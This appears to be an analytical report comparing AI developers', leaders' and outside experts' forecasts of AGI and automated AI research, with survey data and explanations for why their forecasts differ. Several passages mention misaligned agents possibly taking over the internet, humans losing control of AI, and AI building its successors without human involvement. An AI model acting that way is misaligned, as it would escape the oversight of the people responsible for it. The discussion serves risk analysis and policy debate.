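Answers about time varied even more, clustering at opposite ends of the scale. Some employees saved time on tasks where they used Claude, while others spent considerably more. Many in the slower group had to fix Claude's code or work out how it functioned. Others chose to spend longer because Claude helped them test more thoroughly or persist with problems they would once have abandoned. Anthropic suggests that those who saved time may have been giving Claude work they could check quickly.

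Engineers could draw opposite conclusions from using the same model. Some gave Claude tasks outside their expertise, while others preferred familiar work where they could catch its mistakes. One security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only an experienced person would have noticed the problem. An engineer who has seen several such proposals may expect automation to take longer than a colleague who mostly uses Claude for small tools.

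The productivity figures are out of date because the models available at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The differences in experience may persist, given how staff answered the question about time savings a year later.

### Eighteen timelines from 2023

A much smaller survey, *Conjecture internal survey* (Sala, 2023), collected answers from 23 employees of Conjecture, a London company that works on AI safety. Employees gave their timelines by adjusting a probability curve for when AGI would arrive, using the forecasting website Metaculus's definition of AGI. Five people gave no timeline, including one who rejected the premise, which left 18 forecasts.

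Their median dates ranged from 2027 to 2035 and clustered at 2030 and 2035. Sala thought that Metaculus's own forecast at the time, 2031, had probably influenced them.

The employees agreed more about early dates than about late ones. All 18 gave AGI at least a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, but the year by which they gave it a 75% chance ranged from 2029 to 2300, with a median of 2039. An employee at the early end would have seen little point in a ten-year research project that one at the late end might have wanted. The survey tool may partly explain the 2300 answer. Sala suspected that people had focused on their median and not noticed where the curve put their upper limit.

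The same employees estimated the chance that humans would lose control of AI, leading to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median of 22 answers was 70%, and the average was 59% because some people gave much lower figures. Nobody answered below 10%, and a few answered above 80%. When the question included deliberate misuse, the median rose to 80%. The respondents' main complaint was that neither question set a time limit, so some of the spread may come from people assuming different time periods.

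Conjecture's results can't show how the employees of a large developer differ, because they cover only 18 people, who had chosen to work at a company founded on concern about AI. Anthropic's results also may not apply to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, because people often choose an employer whose outlook they share. Staff at those companies could be more divided than Anthropic's, or just as united but around later dates. The LEAP panel includes too few of them to show which is true.

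## How far apart are the companies and their leaders?

Most frontier developers publish little about what their staff expect, but their leaders often give dates in speeches, interviews and essays. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted Nobel-level AI research in several fields within two years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta, said that large language models, the technology behind Claude and ChatGPT, would never reach humanlike intelligence. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) described a clear contrast between the speakers.

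Musk also gave dates at Davos. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collected earlier forecasts, including one from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic's Jack Clark published his forecast in the newsletter *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026).

| Leader | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | Nobel-level research in several fields | Within two years |
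| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor with no human involved | At least 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2025 | AGI | "Probably" before January 2029 |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | October 2025 | A "legitimate AI researcher" | "Plausible" by March 2028 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | By the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
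| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | AI with every human cognitive ability | 50% within the decade |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | January 2026 | Humanlike intelligence from language models | Never |

In the second half of 2026, leaders talked more about speed than about arrival dates. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, some OpenAI leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke openly of AGI's arrival, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Hassabis gave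 his forecast before all this and may have changed it since.

### How much of the gap is definition?

OpenAI defines AGI by the ability to do most economically valuable work, while Hassabis requires all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. A system that could do most office jobs but never originate an important theory would meet OpenAI's definition but not his. Altman has said AI is already starting to slip past AGI towards superintelligence. He and Hassabis could still agree about what every existing model can do.

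The gap also looks smaller when leaders give probabilities. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that Clark puts the chance of AI building its own successor at 30% by 2027. He puts it at 60% by the end of 2028. If the extra 30 points are spread evenly over 2028, he reaches 50% around the end of August that year. Hassabis reaches 50% at the end of 2030, if "within the decade" means this decade. The two dates are about two years and four months apart, less than half the gap between two "AI 2027" co-authors, and Hassabis's milestone is harder to reach than Clark's.

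But Hassabis may have meant ten years from January 2026, which would make the gap more than seven years. Later that week he gave a range of five to ten years, which fits either reading.

### What do they really disagree about?

Hassabis thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs. He says today's systems are weak at learning from a few examples, learning continuously, remembering over long periods, and reasoning and planning.

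Clark agreed in May that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but he doubts that it needs to. He thinks the field mostly advances when people enlarge a working system, find out what breaks and fix it. AI is already good at much of that engineering but still worse than people at some of it. In one test, AI agents had to improve small language models with further training. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, while versions trained by human experts scored 51%.

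Clark and Hassabis disagree on substance. If Clark is right, automated researchers could make rapid progress without a great insight and might eventually find the breakthroughs Hassabis thinks are missing, but if Hassabis is right, they could do a huge amount of engineering and still get stuck.

A recent result in mathematics fits Amodei's forecast but does little to test Hassabis's. In September, an unreleased OpenAI model proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. But Hassabis had said in January that AI would need to come up with important conjectures of its own, which he called "much harder" than proving existing ones.

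LeCun rejects the whole approach. He argues that language is easy compared with the physical world, and that AI needs a "world model", an internal simulation that predicts what will happen next. He also said he could not imagine building agents without this ability. Companies now run many agents based on language models, so either LeCun was wrong about that or the models have learned to predict consequences well enough for much computer work. Neither possibility shows that language models can learn to handle the physical world.

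### When do companies expect to automate AI research?

OpenAI has the clearest target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its wording has become firmer. The company called this date "plausible" in October 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, and said in September 2026 that it was making "strong progress" towards the target.

Anthropic's best-known date is Clark's personal forecast, not a company target. His figures also imply that if AI cannot build its own successor by the end of 2027, there is about a 43% chance it will be able to in 2028 (30 ÷ 70). Clark considers Google DeepMind the most circumspect of the three companies. He quotes the company as saying that alignment research, which aims to make AI follow human intentions and values, should be automated "when feasible".

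Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier companies expect that, between 2027 and 2028, AI will develop its successors without any human involvement. They cite Clark's newsletter and OpenAI's September post, but neither makes so strong a claim. Clark puts the probability at 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that it takes longer, and OpenAI's automated researcher would work under human supervision. OpenAI could therefore meet its March 2028 target while people still approve every important decision.

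Both companies are moving quickly in that direction. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in mid-August and 5.7 in November. These figures measure activity, though, and OpenAI warns that its overall research probably won't speed up as much.

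There is less evidence of what Chinese developers expect, and it is older. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's 2025 cloud conference that AGI was certain to arrive and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Neither statement can be compared closely with American forecasts from late 2026. American leaders often argue that China would not slow down, but that does not show when Chinese developers expect AGI.

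### Jobs and growth

Kahn reported that Amodei expected half of white-collar jobs to disappear within five years. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published days later, Amodei made the narrower claim that AI could displace half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs in one to five years. The difference is large because most white-collar workers are not in entry-level jobs.

Hassabis was less alarmed about the near term. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript of his session with Amodei, he expected AI to disrupt some jobs and create others, affecting internships and junior roles first. After AGI, he said, "we would be in uncharted territory". Part of their disagreement about jobs may therefore come from their different timelines. If Hassabis expected Amodei's version of AI by 2028, he might worry about employment sooner.

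Leaders give fewer figures for growth. Amodei suggests in his essay that sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year might be possible, and the typical answers from his staff imply 17.1%, which is within that range. He expects AI to make society much richer while many people lose their jobs, so a leader who forecasts high growth may still be pessimistic about work.

### How fast should AI develop?

Axios reported that by July 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agreed on regulation. Later that month, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, while employees of several companies were gathering signatures for an open letter about its pace.

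In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported a slower pace in social media posts. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators.

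It is easier to agree that AI should develop more slowly than to agree on how slowly. Amodei's November essay outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working within companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, so it does not yet meet the standard Amodei wants for everyone. The period may be shorter because a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

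Amodei still opposes a pause. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, and that authoritarian states must not build such systems first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees on both points. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. The group therefore wants the US to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown.

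Pachocki's position is close to Amodei's, with more emphasis on defence. He hopes for voluntary slowdowns but argues that companies need much smarter models to protect against dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, says the argument for continuing is circular. A company could reconcile the two ideas by slowing its most dangerous training while building defences with models it trusts. Pachocki does not say how slow that training would be, so two people could endorse his essay and still disagree about whether to start next month's training run.

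### How have earlier forecasts turned out?

Amodei made his best-known forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 (CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, by September 2025 at the latest, and might write essentially all of it in twelve, by March 2026. In August 2026, Der Spiegel (2026) gave Anthropic's figure as more than 80% and reported that developers still had to check the code line by line. By November, Anthropic's share was above 90%. Amodei was right that the share would rise, but the published figures passed 90% about a year late even at a company that makes AI coding tools, and he had not limited his forecast to Anthropic.

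Musk missed by more. In late 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he gave the end of 2026 or 2027 for much the same milestone. When a forecaster's date slips by about a year each year, the latest date deserves little weight on its own.

OpenAI did better with its September 2026 goal of an automated research intern. The company says it met the goal on time, though it measured this itself. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to intervene at least once. That is consistent with an intern, who works under supervision, but it also shows how far OpenAI still had to go to build a researcher that works independently.

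OpenAI has also been too cautious in forecasting AI progress. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The proof of a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 was a much larger discovery than OpenAI expected for that year.

The deadline for one of Amodei's boldest forecasts is near. In Kahn's account of Davos, Amodei predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. In the transcript, he is more hedged, saying that in six to twelve months models might do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do. As of December 2026, "most" is defensible at some AI companies, but "all" is not, because people still choose priorities and correct the agents.

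These few forecasts are famous partly because they were bold, so they are not a reliable basis for estimating how often leaders are wrong. Still, they suggest that leaders are least accurate when they predict that AI will do every task in a category, since the last few tasks can take much longer than the rest.

### What do leaders gain from their forecasts?

Claims of short timelines can help a company raise money and hire. An investor will pay more for a business that may soon automate half of office work than for one that sells a better search engine. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, March 2025) reported that many researchers saw such claims as marketing spin.

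Warnings about risk can also serve a company's interests. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI commercially and preparing to sell shares. A rule that slows every company may protect the one in front. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, sells Anthropic data-centre capacity. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, so a reputation for caution also attracts staff.

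These leaders publicise risks that could drive away customers and investors or lead to regulation, which they would have little reason to do if they only wanted to sell software. Amodei has listed AI companies themselves among the main dangers, because they control huge data centres and can influence millions of users. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules.

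Actions are better evidence of what leaders believe than essays, especially when the company stands to lose by them. Anthropic could lose part of its lead by delaying training, so the delay supports the view that Amodei means what he writes. But Anthropic's share price rose about 8% on the morning he announced the delay and the 14-day wait, so investors do not seem to have expected either to hurt the company much. A company's lobbying can also contradict what its leaders say. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits while Pachocki was calling for safety rules that outside auditors could enforce.

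Nearly everyone making these forecasts has incentives, so readers cannot use them to tell which forecast is right. LeCun's new company is developing an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. Google can fund AI research from its other businesses, so Hassabis may be under less pressure to promise AGI soon, but he also has products to sell. A forecast with a precise milestone, a date and a probability is more useful than a guess about the speaker's motives, because anyone can check it later.

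## Do developers expect more than outside experts, and why?

People who build frontier AI mostly expect faster progress than outside experts do. Nobody seems to have published a survey that asked large groups of both the same questions at the same time, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The best evidence about outsiders comes from LEAP, which surveys a panel of experts, "superforecasters" and members of the public. According to Murphy and colleagues, most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

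### What the panel expects

LEAP's eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, and how long the tasks would be that AI could do at that success rate by the end of 2026. The median answers were:

| | Eight-hour tasks | Task length by the end of 2026 |
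|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

When the survey opened, the best published result was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast.

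The experts' date of 2030 also looks late. Chan and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months before that. Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. AI would have reached eight hours in September 2026 at the faster pace, and would reach it in February 2027 at the slower one.

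LEAP's experts had made a similar mistake a few months earlier. In late 2025 they forecast that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than they expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The benchmark had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and other models had between them already solved three.

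The experts did better on mathematics, though only on average. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%. OpenAI's proof came in September 2026, 14 years before the deadline. That counts heavily against the experts who answered below 30%, though a single event can't show that 60% was the wrong probability.

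The panel expects AGI decades later than the companies' leaders do. LEAP's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and multiplying that by 50% gives a 40% chance by 2050. Their 75% point was 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50% in about 2057. Medians from separate questions don't multiply exactly, but the overall median is probably later than 2050.

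The LEAP panel's expectations of AI's impact have risen slightly. LEAP uses a scale on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Forecasts of catastrophe differ even more than forecasts of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades with the LEAP experts' 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. LEAP defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, which should be more likely than extinction. However, Amodei has not always meant extinction. In a 2022 memo, he gave a 20% to 30% chance of humanity's "destruction or permanent stunting", and stunting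 could happen without any deaths. The memo is quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), a summary of Washington Post reporting.

Shorter timelines explain only part of this gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers LEAP's ninth wave, experts gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050 if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Even if the whole panel expected rapid progress, Amodei's estimate would still be five times theirs.

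### Two outside groups, two conclusions

Some outsiders expect AI to progress as fast as any developer does. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

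This change was sudden. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. That month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly moved and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

They changed their minds mainly because of METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It combined the results of many tests into one score for each of Anthropic's models. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about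 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival date by extending three trends. The recent trend in AI's research ability gave July or September 2027, the trend in the speed-ups that staff report gave mid-2028, and the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do gave late 2027. Among the runs of their own model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median arrival date was February 2027.

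The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it seems, because several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. The 1.9 is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions give values from 1.1 to 2.9. If the true figure were 1.1, AI would be speeding up progress by only about 8%, and the main reason for the new forecast would disappear. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power for training could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence.

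The group has overestimated the speed of AI progress before. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their "AI 2027" scenario. They later revised that figure to 75%, and they now think AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. The group is responding to evidence, since it revises its dates in both directions, but its next revision could be just as large.

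Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a very different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures update. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think people should ask how to make trials faster, not treat the delay as permanent. Their view grew out of Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which also counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

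Both groups could be right about a lot. Lifland and colleagues are forecasting what will happen inside AI companies, which can use a better model in their own research almost immediately, whereas a hospital or a ministry can't adopt one that quickly.

They do disagree about AI research itself. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is a serious objection to relying on METR's score, because most of its tests have clear goals and checkable results. The score could rise twice as fast as before without open-ended research speeding up nearly as much.

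Some evidence on the other side comes from Chan and colleagues, who cite a system that handled a whole project by itself, from the first idea through the experiments to the written paper. Reviewers for a workshop at a leading conference accepted the result. But workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

### What researchers said in interviews

Surveys rarely show why people expect what they do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

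Seventeen of them described roughly the same path to automated AI research. AI first makes human researchers faster, then handles parts of a project while people direct it, and finally runs the whole research cycle. They disagreed about whether steady improvements would be enough to get there. Most of the current frontier researchers thought so. Academics' views varied more, and several thought AI would first need a conceptual breakthrough. The former frontier researchers were split, while those from nonprofits and the rest of industry mostly expected major obstacles.

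Where people worked did not determine what they thought, though. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, while a researcher at a frontier company thought that data might limit how far AI could improve itself.

Sixteen interviewees named something that could limit or redirect progress. Computing power came up in 11 interviews and data in five. Some thought a shortage of computing power was an engineering problem that companies would solve by building more, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth.

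Fifteen people, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. A PhD student said that nobody can tell in advance which idea will change the field, so it is hard to train a model to find one. Two interviewees thought that AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. A frontier researcher argued that once models can reliably judge their own answers, human researchers' time will no longer limit progress.

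The interviewees disagreed less about the risks. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would speed up all the others. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, so many of the academics who doubted an intelligence explosion still accepted that one was possible.

Interviewees also disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Vague limits, such as "autonomous self-improvement", are hard to measure, while precise ones, such as benchmark scores, are easy to measure but may have little to do with the danger. Interviewees also worried about how to verify compliance, and about setting limits so early that they block useful work or so late that they are useless. A former frontier researcher called red lines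 "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all interviewees supported more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research.

Field and colleagues found ten of their 25 interviewees through recommendations or professional contacts and chose others because they had published on the subject, so the sample was not random and the group had probably thought about self-improvement more than most researchers have. Some of the counts are also shaky. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to keep their best research models increasingly for internal use, but according to the results section, only half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected this. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the transcripts for some of them. The interviews are more useful for the arguments people made than for the percentages.

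The interviews are more than a year old. Several interviewees said they would change their minds if AI could do long coding tasks, and AI has since become much better at those. Interviewing the same 25 people again would show whether the sceptics among them have changed their views.

### How much work is left for people?

The disagreement about ideas and execution can have large consequences even between people who agree on how good AI is. Suppose two engineers both think AI makes the tasks it can do twenty times faster, and they are considering a research project that takes people 100 days.

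The first engineer thinks AI can speed up 90 days of the work. Those 90 days shrink to 4.5, people still need 10 days for the rest, and the project takes 14.5 days, so research goes 6.9 times faster. The second thinks AI can speed up only 50 days of the work. Those 50 days shrink to 2.5, the rest still takes 50, and research goes 1.9 times faster.

The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is:

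speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share. If *s* doubled to 40, the first engineer's figure would rise to 8.2 and the second's would barely change. Even infinitely fast AI would only double the second engineer's pace. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% would increase the first engineer's figure more than doubling *s* would, because it halves the work left for people.

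The same formula suggests that current evidence may settle little of this disagreement. AI would produce the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues infer if it made about 43% of research work twenty times faster. They stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much bigger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive, so the real share would have to be higher. But both engineers could accept an estimate of around half for today and still disagree about whether the share will reach 90%, because today's speed-up does not reveal that.

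The formula also assumes the leftover work is fixed, but it may not be. If AI makes experiments quick, a team could try ten mediocre ideas instead of spending weeks choosing one, so good judgement would matter less. The team would need enough computing power to run all ten experiments, which may be why so many of Field's interviewees mentioned computing power.

If AI eventually does all the work, the disagreement shifts to how quickly research gets harder. Chan and colleagues model software quality, *A*, as growing at a rate proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β, where λ measures how much extra progress more researchers bring and β measures how much harder new improvements become to find. The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ ÷ β. Their central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling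 takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, which gives the paper's result of a tenfold acceleration within about 18 months.

If λ is instead 0.8 and β is 1, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and nine of them take just over six years. An *r* of 0.8 is well within the evidence, since it lies inside the 90% range for two of the three AI subfields that supplied the estimates.

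Chan and colleagues give reasons the estimates could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips, which would make the true *r* lower. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would make *r* higher. Data could also become a bottleneck, because the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace, and AI-generated data may not replace it in every field.

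Much of the data needed to settle these questions, Chan and colleagues add, exists only inside the companies.

### Do developers know something others don't?

The simplest explanation for the gap is that developers have better information, because they use unreleased models and see daily how fast the technology is improving. One former frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that people in the labs remember the objections from two and four years ago and have seen them proved false.

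The AI Futures update is the best evidence for this explanation. A group of outsiders learned more about what was happening inside Anthropic and moved their forecasts much earlier within three months. METR's May result for Mythos is another example, since Anthropic's staff could have known about the model's abilities before METR published them. If Field's interviewees are right that companies will keep more of their best research models to themselves, insiders' information advantage will grow.

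Better information can't fully explain why developers expect more, because LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on the programming benchmark, which was public. The Forecasting Research Institute had already found that specialists and superforecasters forecast too little progress on three older public benchmarks. Superforecasters also have no special access to the companies, but their forecast date for AI handling eight-hour tasks was two years earlier than the experts'.

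Knowing more about AI's abilities also does not make someone an authority on its effects. Seeing next year's model early helps an engineer predict what it can do, but not how quickly hospitals will buy it. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's earlier predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Most of the technical forecasts held up, but most of those about politics and culture did not.

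### Do believers join, or does the job make them believe?

Developers may also expect more because people with high expectations of AI are more likely to become developers. Some of Field's interviewees said "deep believers" leave academia for frontier labs.

Self-selection could have a large effect. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 AI researchers expect automated research by 2028, and half of them join a frontier company, compared with 5% of the other 800. The company would then have 100 researchers who expect automated research by 2028 and 40 who don't. About 71% of its researchers would hold that view, compared with 20% of the whole field, even though no one had changed their mind.

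Anthropic's screening of recruits could strengthen the effect. Candidates had to pass a "culture interview", even for back-office and policy jobs, according to a Washington Post report excerpted on Slashdot. In a text to an unsuccessful candidate, a hiring manager described it as a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview. The interview may have tested whether candidates cared about safety rather than whether they expected AI to advance quickly, but the two often go together.

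Once people join Anthropic, they hear a lot from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who writes essays and long internal memos and speaks to the whole company twice a month. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company's culture and reported that staff treat certain beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans. Many of those interviewed were anonymous, and people who leave a company may be more critical of it than those who stay. Still, the account fits what current researchers at frontier companies told Field and colleagues. They said they regularly discussed AI that improves itself and that their leaders encouraged them to.

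If staff anchor their forecasts on these talks, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The poll doesn't show whether the 91% of Anthropic's staff who expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 reached that view separately or together.

University culture pushes the other way, towards lower forecasts. A professor told Field and colleagues that academics assume anyone who isn't criticising doesn't know enough. Another academic said that colleagues might deride someone who talked about an intelligence explosion as "a bit of a crackpot", and a frontier researcher thought that academics feared losing funding. So the gap may exist partly because outsiders make forecasts that are too low in order to sound sensible. LEAP's record on benchmarks is consistent with that.

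### Does money explain it?

Leaders and employees who own shares can profit from bold public forecasts, but they have far less to gain from their answers to a staff poll. LEAP provides a limited test of whether financial interests affect survey answers too. In it, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry professionals and those of computer scientists, economists or policy researchers, which suggests that working in industry is not enough to make people exaggerate. But few of the industry professionals worked at frontier developers, so the result cannot rule out an effect among people with the most valuable shares.

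Money may indirectly bias even people who answer honestly. An engineer who has turned down other jobs to hold shares in an AI company has a reason to notice good news about AI and overlook the bad. Anonymity would not remove that bias, though a cash prize for accuracy might reduce it.

### How could anyone tell the explanations apart?

The explanations differ in when they predict people's forecasts will change. A company could test them by asking recruits for their timelines in their first week, before they see internal models, and again every six months. Outside researchers could also show some experts the evidence that staff see and then ask for new forecasts.

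| If the gap comes mainly from | New recruits | After a year in the job | Outside experts who see the internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | Forecast like outsiders | Earlier dates, mostly among staff who see unreleased models | Move most of the way to the staff's view |
| Self-selection | Already forecast like their new colleagues | Little change | Little change |
| Incentives | Depends on what they stand to gain | Later dates once they sell their shares, or when accuracy pays | Little change |
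| Shared culture | Forecast like outsiders | Earlier dates in every department, close to the leaders' own | Little change |

Forecasts from staff without access to unreleased models would be especially useful. If an accountant's timeline shortens as much as an engineer's over the same year, shared culture explains the change better than inside information does. But the accountant might have asked the engineer, so researchers would also need to ask people why their timelines changed.

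Former employees could provide another test, because they remember the internal models but no longer work within the company's culture, and some sell their shares. Field and colleagues interviewed four former employees, whose views were mixed. This could mean that leaving changes people's minds, or that people with doubts are more likely to leave. Four people are too few to show which, and a useful study would need forecasts from before and after each person left.

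Comparing companies would help show whether developers' forecasts come from inside information or from company culture. Engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all see powerful unreleased models, so if that information drives their forecasts, the three workforces should roughly agree. Hassabis's later date for AGI suggests they may not, but he is only one person, and he uses a demanding definition of AGI.

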